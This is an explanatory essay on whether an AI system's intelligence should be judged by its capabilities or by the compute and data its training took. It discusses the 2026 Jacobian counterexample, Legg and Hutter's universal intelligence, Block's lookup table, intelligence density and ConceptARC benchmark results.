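# Should an AI system's intelligence be judged by what it can do or by what its training took?

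## What does it mean to judge an AI system by what it can do or by what its training took?

People use two standards to judge how intelligent an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. One is the range and difficulty of what the system can do. The other is how much skill its makers produced for the resources they used, mainly computation and data. The best current systems do better by the first standard than by the second, because they solve problems that experts could not but train on more text than any person could read.

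The Jacobian conjecture, posed by the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is a compact example. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that around any input there is a small region in which no two inputs share an output. Keller conjectured that such a map must be reversible everywhere.

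In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found a map in three variables that breaks the rule. Its determinant is −2 at every point, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that a computer had checked the result by the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it independently with different proof-checking software.

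Some readers considered this plainly intelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* found at least some creativity in the result and placed AI in "superhuman territory". The essay drew on a post by the Fields Medalist Terence Tao on his blog, What's new, titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Tao explained that a blind search would almost certainly have missed the counterexample, because more than a thousand coefficients must cancel to zero at once for the determinant to be constant, and a map of this kind has far fewer coefficients to adjust. In November, Anthropic's models went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expected people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their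 hardest mental pursuit.

Others looked at the Jacobian result and shrugged. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, whom the newsletter essay *Brute intelligence* quotes, said it was exactly what he would expect of AI. A counterexample can be short and still go unfound, because searching for it is such a pain. The essay's title is its name for the method: a machine makes hundreds of educated guesses, tests them, adjusts and carries on. Such a machine is "not necessarily smarter" than today's mathematicians, only faster. (The essay then asks what difference is left between smarter and fast enough.)

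Everyone in this exchange accepts the counterexample. They disagree about whether the resources used to produce it should change anyone's opinion of the system, and "resources" can mean several different things.

### Training and use

A large language model such as Claude is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output does too. Engineers then run enormous amounts of text through the network, split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program compares this prediction with the actual next token, works out which way to shift each parameter to make the error slightly smaller, shifts them all a little, and moves on to more text. The model's average error across unseen text is its log-perplexity, and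 lower is better.

That stage is pre-training. Developers usually follow it with more training on example conversations and on problems with checkable answers, where the program reinforces whatever produced a correct solution. The parameters stay fixed once training stops. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, stress that a model does not change while it runs and that improving it takes another training run. A model can still write notes during a long task and read them back later, but this does not change its parameters.

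Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The model no longer has to calculate corrections to its parameters, so the rule of thumb drops to two FLOP per parameter per token. If the same network writes a million tokens, enough to fill several novels, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one thirty-millionth of what its training took.

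The cost of inference varies widely with the task. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks AI announcements, noted OpenAI's statement that it had spent under $2,000 on each of ten long-open problems, at the prices it charges for an existing model. Willison added that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. At the high end, OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over some 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to a company statement that Willison reproduced. None of these figures includes training, so people who disagree about whether a proof was expensive may be counting different costs.

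Training data is the text or other experience that a model learns from. The amount of data can change separately from compute. For example, engineers can double the compute without adding data by doubling the size of the network or by training on the same text twice. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Riemer and Peter estimate that a current model learns from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

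Energy is a separate measure from FLOP, because the same number of FLOP takes less electricity on a more efficient chip. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists AI's "substantially higher energy demands" as a possible drawback compared with biological intelligence. Prabhu and Mathur (2026), in *India’s AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, compare the brain's 20 watts with the more than 100,000 processors that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra. Neither figure is an amount of energy, since watts measure the rate of energy use and the other figure is a count of processors. To compare the totals, one would have to multiply the brain's wattage by years of life, then convert the processor count into power and multiply that by the length of the training run.

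### Three claims about resources

When people bring up what a system took to build, they may be making any of three claims.

The compute view treats computation as a sign of intelligence, so the more of it went into training a model, the smarter the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence. Brock (2026) quotes and attacks this claim in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, discusses a looser version, the slogan "Scale is all you need", which also counts training data. The boldest version makes the FLOP itself the unit of intelligence.

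On the efficiency view, a system's intelligence depends on how much skill it gains for each unit of experience or computation. If two systems are equally skilled, the one that needed more training is less intelligent. Prabhu and Mathur appeal to this idea when they point out that a child learns what a chair is from a handful of chairs. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a formal definition of intelligence on the same idea.

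These two claims can imply opposite rankings of the same two models, even if Altman's formula is exactly right. If one model used 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and another used 10²⁶, the formula gives them intelligences of 24 and 26, ignoring inference and using base-ten logarithms. The second model is smarter by this measure, but it used a hundred times as much compute, so its intelligence per FLOP is about 92 times lower. The same reversal happens whenever skill rises with compute but less than proportionally.

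The remaining claim, the discount, is that a system had so much computing power behind it that we learn little about intelligence from its success. This claim is older than language models. According to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, headlines asked whether it was truly intelligent, and the answer at the time was "mostly no". In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) reasons similarly about the recent proofs, though he calls them an achievement without reservation. Mathematics, like chess, follows formal rules, which in Frank's view made it a natural target for machines that apply rules step by step. Humans also gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

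Much of the discounting concerns the computation a system uses when it runs, more than its training. Deep Blue, for example, did its searching during the game. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, makes a similar allowance for speed. In August 2026, Gowers called OpenAI's ten results "extraordinarily impressive". Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, then argued that if the models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, they should already have produced a flood of results, given how fast they work, and they hadn't. Gowers expected the post to date quickly. By early October, OpenAI had released more than 300 results, by Frank's count.

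Whether "brute force" explains the Jacobian counterexample depends on what the term means. If it means trying possibilities without guidance, it is a poor explanation, given Tao's count of the equations. If it means making a very large number of well-chosen guesses, it may be a fair description, but then the question is whether making well-chosen guesses in bulk is a kind of intelligence, and counting FLOP can't answer that.

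### Three invented systems

Suppose three companies each train a system and give it the same test of 100 new problems. All the numbers here are invented.

| System | Problems solved | Training compute | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 billion |
| Birch | 60 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 billion |
| Cedar | 30 | 10²³ FLOP | 100 million |

Birch's training used the most compute but not the most data, because its makers built a bigger network and ran their examples through it many times. The capability view holds that a system is as intelligent as the range and difficulty of what it can do, so we can apply it using only the column of problems solved. We can apply the compute view using only the FLOP column. To apply the efficiency view, we have to choose what to divide by, and that choice affects the result.

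| Standard | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability view: problems solved | Alder (80) | Birch (60) | Cedar (30) |
| Compute view: training FLOP | Birch (10²⁶) | Alder (10²⁵) | Cedar (10²³) |
| Efficiency view: problems solved per 10²³ FLOP | Cedar (30) | Alder (0.8) | Birch (0.06) |
| Efficiency view: problems solved per 100 million examples | Cedar (30) | Birch (6) | Alder (0.8) |

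People who agree on every number in the first table can still rank the systems in four different orders. Ranking by compute reverses the order by problems solved per FLOP, and ranking by capability reverses the order by problems solved per example.

Simple division, though, would rank a system that solved one easy problem after a thousand examples above all three, with a score of 100,000 on the bottom row. Sample efficiency avoids this by fixing the level of skill first and then counting the examples each learner needed to reach it. Suppose we find from Alder's training records that it could already solve 30 problems after 50 million examples. Cedar needed 100 million. Alder is then the more sample-efficient learner up to that level. It came last on the bottom row because most of its examples went into the harder problems that Cedar never solved.

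Division also requires a numerator measured in equal units. Problems solved can at least be counted, but intelligence may not come in equal units, which is Brock's objection to Altman's formula too. Following the psychologist Joel Michell, Brock points out that an IQ score places a person relative to a reference group and has no zero, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

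The discount gives no ranking here. Someone who suspects that Alder got its 80 by brute force would have to find out how it reached its answers, including how many attempts it made at each problem, and neither table shows that.

### Seventy definitions

The word "intelligence" has no fixed meaning that picks out one of these rankings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and reported that no standard one existed. Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", is about capability. Ray Kurzweil's is closer to efficiency, since it concerns using "optimally limited resources", including time, to achieve goals. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. None of the definitions measures intelligence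 by the amount of computation used to make a system. This is weak evidence against the compute view, because the list predates large language models and a sign of intelligence need not be part of its definition.

Legg and Hutter thought it too pessimistic to conclude that intelligence cannot be defined. They found that many of the definitions overlap, and condensed the common parts into their own definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They conceded that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

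Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, approaches this question with a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when scientists replace a loose everyday word with an exact one, it makes more sense to ask how satisfactory the replacement is than whether it is right or wrong. He judged a new concept by whether it stays close enough to ordinary use, is exact, leads to useful general laws, and is simple. In Chen's example, defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but would fail because nobody means that by the word.

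Scholars had spent years attacking one another's definitions of probability when Carnap concluded that they had been defining two different things: how strongly evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. Both concepts were legitimate, and no wider concept covered both. The same may be true of "intelligence", although Chen hopes for a single definition and prefers one based on prediction. Riemer and Peter go further in the other direction. They hold that the question of whether a person or an AI model is more intelligent has no answer, because there is no single scale on which to rank both.

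Carnap's approach is to ask what each definition is useful for. A mathematician who wants a conjecture settled this month has reason to pick Alder, however much training it took. A company with only a few thousand examples of a new task would care more about how quickly each system learns, and would want to see the training records before choosing.

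## Why judge intelligence by what a system can do?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour. A judge exchanges typed messages with either a person or a program, and the program passes if the judge can't reliably tell which it is. Because the judge learns nothing about how the program works or what it took to build, the Turing test is an early form of the capability view. Turing barely used the word "intelligence", though. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, counted one use in Turing's paper after the title.

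AI models now pass the Turing test. In a 2025 test at the University of California San Diego, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took humans for human, according to the university's writer Erika Johnson. Nothing can be more human than a human, so the judges must have had a partly mistaken idea of how people type. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report a related complaint that the test measures humanness more than intelligence, because a program may have to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes some people who infer from a pass that the models show signs of thinking, and others who accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent.

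### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. They took their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

On the left, Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions. On the right:

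- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. A game of chess with a reward for winning is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward has a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
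- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 as k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

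The weights reward breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 3, 5 and 10 bits long, giving them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned 0.9 in the most complex environment and nothing in the other two would score about 0.0009. A generalist that earned 0.5 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score about 0.078, nearly ninety times as much.

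The formula contains no term for what it took to build the agent. Legg and Hutter considered definitions that mention limited resources, including Kurzweil's, and judged the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real system faces such limits anyway, and wrong if it means judging intelligence relative to resources, which we don't normally do. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter did think that engineers should seek the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they didn't consider this efficiency part of what "intelligence" means.

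Speed of learning affects the score, because an agent that takes a thousand tries to discover what earns a reward has missed a lot of reward by then. But the score only counts what happens after the test starts, so it includes no penalty for a language model's pre-training or for a person's schooling or evolutionary history.

The formula has serious problems as a practical measure. No program can compute K for every environment, and the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure program length. The weights also shrink so fast that an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Research mathematics or running a business would surely take more bits than that, so nearly all of the score comes from tiny pattern games. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. If not, the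 formula doesn't measure what most people mean by intelligence.

### Capabilities and risk

Researchers who assess real systems use cruder scales. In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They defined AGI by capabilities rather than processes, so a system doesn't have to think like a human or be conscious to qualify. They graded systems on performance (how well a system does compared with skilled adults) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). An "Expert" system, for example, performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults.

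*Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, applies the two scales to the chess program AlphaZero, which outperforms every human on roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks. That percentage can only be a guess, since nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks.

CeSIA prefers to judge AI systems by their capabilities because a system that can deceive people or plan an attack is equally dangerous whether it learned efficiently or memorised everything. CeSIA also quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who advised in 2023 that people discussing risk should "talk about capabilities, not intelligence". Krakovna worried that listeners would connect intelligence with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody has defined the word well. This is good advice for discussing risk, but it doesn't explain what intelligence is.

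### The Nature essay

Others have kept the word and applied it to current models. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. They treated humans as the clearest example of general intelligence and asked what we require of them. We look for ability across many areas (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). We don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either.

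Johnson recounts an essay in which Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. Writing before most of this year's mathematical proofs appeared, they credited large language models (LLMs) with the lower two tiers, which is already more than we ask of most people. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too".

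On Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses tasks that need a body as an "anthropocentric bias", even though the definition was already about humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the essay treats general intelligence and AGI as if they were the same. These are fair complaints, because a capability standard is unclear unless its list of tasks is clear.

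The essay compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked, and concludes that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner replied that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the essay asserts the opposite without much argument. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) described a gap in capabilities, writing that law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often have reasons they never write down, which models therefore can't learn from text.

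In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the software engineering researcher Meyer puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, asking them for an experiment with clear criteria at which humans succeed and AI tools fail. Chen and colleagues likewise complain about theories that predict failure just beyond whatever AI has achieved so far. These arguments work well against someone who says that AI will never do some task, but not against someone who thinks that intelligence is more than doing tasks.

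### Four arguments for the capability view

Supporters of the capability view rely on at least four arguments, which can be set out as premises and conclusions.

| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| We judge people by how well they perform, not by their years of schooling. | Machines should face the same standard as people. | We should judge machines by performance, not by training. |
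| An achievement is the same achievement wherever it came from. | Intelligence is the ability to produce such achievements. | A costly origin doesn't make a system less intelligent. |
| A system's effects on the world follow from what it can do. | We want to measure intelligence mainly to predict those effects. | We should measure what a system can do. |
| Developers often keep training compute secret. | Outsiders need a standard that they can apply. | We should use a standard that doesn't depend on training compute. |

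The premise about schooling is only partly true. According to Legg and Hutter, psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age, estimated from a test, by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120, while a twelve-year-old with the same performance had an IQ of 100. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, but they still compare children with others of the same age. So we do take into account how long children have had to learn when we judge them, though we are less likely to do this with adults.

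Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, criticised the demand for equal standards in a comment on Daily Nous. When we infer that someone is intelligent from what they say, we also know that a human brain produced the words and that the person isn't reading them off a phone. Maudlin compared this to recognising fruit in a grocery shop, where a glance is enough unless we know that people have been making convincing fakes. So it need not be biased to treat the same behaviour as good evidence of intelligence in a person and weaker evidence in a machine. This is a good reason to test machines more carefully than people, but not to think they will fail.

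Chen and colleagues defend the claim about origins with an example that Elisa Freschi quotes on Daily Nous. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true of their chess, but most people would probably guess that the one-year master was brighter, and someone who holds the efficiency view would insist on it. The example persuades only those who already accept that intelligence is the skill itself. Freschi objected that it also understates the difference in scale. Infants learn a language from so much less data than a model does that Freschi thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns and a model relies on sheer quantity.

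The argument from effects is sound if the purpose is prediction or safety, but people want to measure intelligence for other reasons. An employer, for example, may want to know how a system would cope with a job that didn't exist when its developer tested it, and a list of its current skills may not show that.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and that the company did not reveal the sizes of more recent models. Without a model's size, outsiders can't estimate its training compute by the usual rule of thumb. Anyone with an account can test the model, which makes capability the more convenient standard. But a hidden fact can still be important, as a sprinter's secret drug use is. Secrecy also makes capability tests less reliable, because a tester who doesn't know what was in the training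 data can't be sure that the model hadn't already seen the questions.

### Right answers from the wrong process

In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people unintentionally made when it reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell treats the case as a warning for AI research. It illustrates the strongest objection to the capability view, that a system can behave correctly through a process that has little to do with intelligence.

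The simplest way to succeed without intelligence is by luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. Players who answer "yes" get the note, and players who answer "no" lose it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter deal with luck by averaging over many environments, because an unintelligent player's luck won't last across them.

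Deep Blue, the usual example of brute force, examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives it a very low score because it could only play chess, not because it relied on search. They argue that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. The capability view can therefore explain why Deep Blue wasn't very intelligent without considering how much computation it used.

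The same reply works against a commenter on Leiter Reports who compared AI to a projectile from a huge cannon. The commenter wrote that it would be silly to compare the projectile's speed with a bird's and say "we achieved flight", and that it is just as silly to compare people with machines that have far more data, memory and energy. Perhaps, the commenter suggested, a machine should have to match a human who uses the same energy and space. But a cannonball can't take off again, turn or choose where to land, so a test of what it can do already separates it from a bird. Meyer's comparison is with an airliner, which flies without flapping its wings. An airliner also flies despite burning far more energy than any bird.

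In 1980, the philosopher John Searle aimed his Chinese Room argument at machines with much broader abilities. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the symbols against the rules, copies out the reply they prescribe and passes it back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word, and in Searle's view neither does the room as a whole. A computer also follows rules for symbols, so Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

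Meyer calls this circular, because Searle judges from how the man works that he doesn't know Chinese, even though everything the man does suggests that he knows it. That criticism is too hasty, because the man would tell us in English that he doesn't know Chinese, and nobody disputes it. The dispute is over whether his ignorance shows anything about the whole system of man, room and book. The usual objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. In any case, Searle grants that the room can answer the questions. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean capability can therefore accept the whole story and call the room intelligent, leaving open whether it understands anything.

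### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block published an objection in 1981 that is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. When someone types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply listed next to it. It would pass a Turing test of that length without working anything out, but almost nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin used the example against Chen and colleagues, writing that the only intelligent party would be the people who programmed the table.

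The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates its size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store one string, the table would need 10³²⁰ universes. Conversations of only 20 words would use up every atom. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, more than there are atoms.

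In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2011) uses the table to separate what is possible in principle from what is possible with limited resources. The table is finite, so a computer could pass the Turing test in principle. But its size grows exponentially, with each extra word multiplying it. Aaronson lists several people who had raised this distinction before, including Block himself and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. On Shieber's account, an intelligent system can respond sensibly to any series of messages without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

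Current models are far smaller than that. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. It can't store a separate reply for every possible conversation, as Block's machine does, so it must use the same stored numbers to produce replies to an enormous variety of conversations.

Maudlin considers the size of the table "beside the point". Once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how big the system has to be. Maudlin adds that we now have the answer, because language models are unintelligent systems that produce mostly good outputs and fit in a building. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute. Maudlin is right about the logic, since Block's table, whatever its size, is a counterexample to the claim that good behaviour by itself makes a system intelligent.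 The reply from size still supports the weaker claim that good behaviour is strong evidence of intelligence in any machine someone could actually build.

Legg and Hutter said that they did "not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside", but anyone who rules out Block's machine because of its size does care, at least a little. The capability view should therefore include some limit on resources. That limit applies to the finished system, not to how it was made. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that perhaps a small, efficient program could pass the Turing test, but finding it would take exponential resources. Such a program would meet Shieber's condition whatever resources its makers had used to find it. So the reply to Block does not support marking a system down for its training compute.

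The reply also works only for open-ended tests. A table of answers to a fixed exam is easy to store. If an exam has 1,000 questions and each answer takes 100 bits, the table takes 100,000 bits, a tiny fraction of a large model's size. Many possible systems fall between such a table and Block's machine, storing some answers, or parts of answers, and working out the rest.

### Counting the system's size

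Choi bases a definition of intelligence density on the difference between storing answers and working them out. It is the base-two logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the number of bits needed to describe the system. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. Choi's main example is multiplication.

| System | Size | Problems covered | Intelligence density |
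|---|---|---|---|
| Table of one-digit products | 567 bits | 81 | 0.011 |
| Table of products up to 99 × 99 | about 137,000 bits | 9,801 | 0.0001 |
| Multiplication algorithm, ten-digit numbers | 667 bits | about 10²⁰ | 0.1 |
| Multiplication algorithm, 100-digit numbers | 667 bits | about 10²⁰⁰ | 1.0 |

The algorithm contains the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting digits. Those rules stay the same length however long the numbers are, so the algorithm's density keeps rising, while a table has to grow with every new problem and its density falls towards zero. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its size stays fixed and its density grows without limit as the range of problems grows. By this test Block's machine knows nothing. Choi also argues that Searle's rulebook must contain real algorithms, because people can ask infinitely many arithmetic questions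 in Chinese and a finite book can't list all the answers. Long before, David Dowe had similarly suggested that a machine taking the Turing test should be required to hold its knowledge in compressed form.

The definition neatly separates a table from an algorithm, but it gives odd results as a measure of intelligence. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, which is higher than a human brain's on any fixed set of problems, and a simple multiplication program "knows" its subject in the same sense that a person does. Correctness doesn't count, so a program that got every product wrong in a systematic way would do as well as one that got them right. Choi accepts this and leaves correctness for someone else to judge. Nobody has yet calculated the density of a language model, because that would require finding out how many of its outputs are independent.

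Choi's position on training is close to Legg and Hutter's. Choi grants that two systems with the same density may have needed very different amounts of data, and that François Chollet's definition accounts for this difference while density doesn't. Choi writes that density measures "the final state, not the path".

### Mitchell's criticism of benchmarks

AI companies mostly test their systems with fixed exams, known as benchmarks, so the worry about stored answers is a practical one. Mitchell criticizes these tests on several grounds in The Yale Review. One is contamination, which happens when the training data includes test questions or close copies of them. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Another is that a score counts right answers but doesn't show whether the system could handle small changes to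 the questions. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse.

A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. One neural network learned to identify malignant skin lesions with high accuracy, partly by detecting the rulers that doctors had often placed next to malignant lesions in the photographs. Finally, Mitchell objects to giving AI systems exams designed for people. We can learn something about future lawyers from the bar exam partly because no candidate has memorised thousands of books.

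Mitchell's group tested how much this matters with ConceptARC, a simpler version of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its 480 puzzles rely on ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people originally got 91% of the puzzles right and GPT-4 got 25%.

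In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three newer models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the finished grid and for the rule in words. The team read the rules and sorted them into those that used the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. The human answers and rules came from the earlier study.

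One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the code numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example, but the code numbers were arbitrary, and Gemini's final grid was wrong. In another puzzle the answer was the middle colour. Claude got the right answer, but by choosing the second-smallest code number among the least frequent colours.

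| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models in the table received the grids as numbers and could write and run short programs. The figure for people is lower than the original 91% because it counts only first attempts.

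o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it relied on the intended ideas less often. The size of the difference is uncertain because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People solved about 68% of the puzzles in the intended way if all of those rules were as intended, and about 54% if none were, compared with at most about 55% for o3. People also saw coloured pictures, with no code numbers to mislead them, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers.

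Accuracy can also understate a system's ability. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it found the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the correct grid only 29.2% of the time, so it often failed puzzles whose rule it had found. Beger and colleagues therefore distinguish performance (the score) from competence (the general ability the score is supposed to measure).

Someone who holds the capability view can accept nearly all of this. An unintended rule matters because it will fail on some future puzzle. That failure is a lack of capability, and a bigger and more varied test would reveal it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles, checked 1,600 of them by hand and set ten test grids for each puzzle, compared with three in ConceptARC. They tried only models that anyone can download. The best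 got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the patterns of numbers that the models produced internally while working on each puzzle. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules and layouts were different. The models had learned general ideas that apply across many puzzles, which a table of stored answers would not contain. However, these ideas were mostly about operations rather than the concepts the puzzle designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside".

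Mitchell remains doubtful about how far such learning goes. In a March 2026 interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said she didn't think language models yet had the internal models of the world needed to deal with novelty. A fixed benchmark is a poor way to settle this, because its problems stop being new once developers can train on them, as they now can with the 1,600 puzzles Mondorf and colleagues have published.

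## What does solving open problems show about intelligence?

Open problems avoid the weakness of a fixed benchmark, because developers can't put an answer in the training data if no one has found it. The research institute Epoch AI built such a test from 68 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. None of them had a known solution in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have memorised one. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can limit comparisons of later models to the problems that were still open when their training data ended.

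Open problems are good evidence for two other reasons. Skilled people have tried them and failed, so we don't have to rely on a test designer's judgment that they are hard. And a computer can check a proof even if no person could have found it. Mathematicians usually do this in a programming language called Lean. A person or model writes every step of the proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before, so a valid proof passes even if people find it ugly or baffling.

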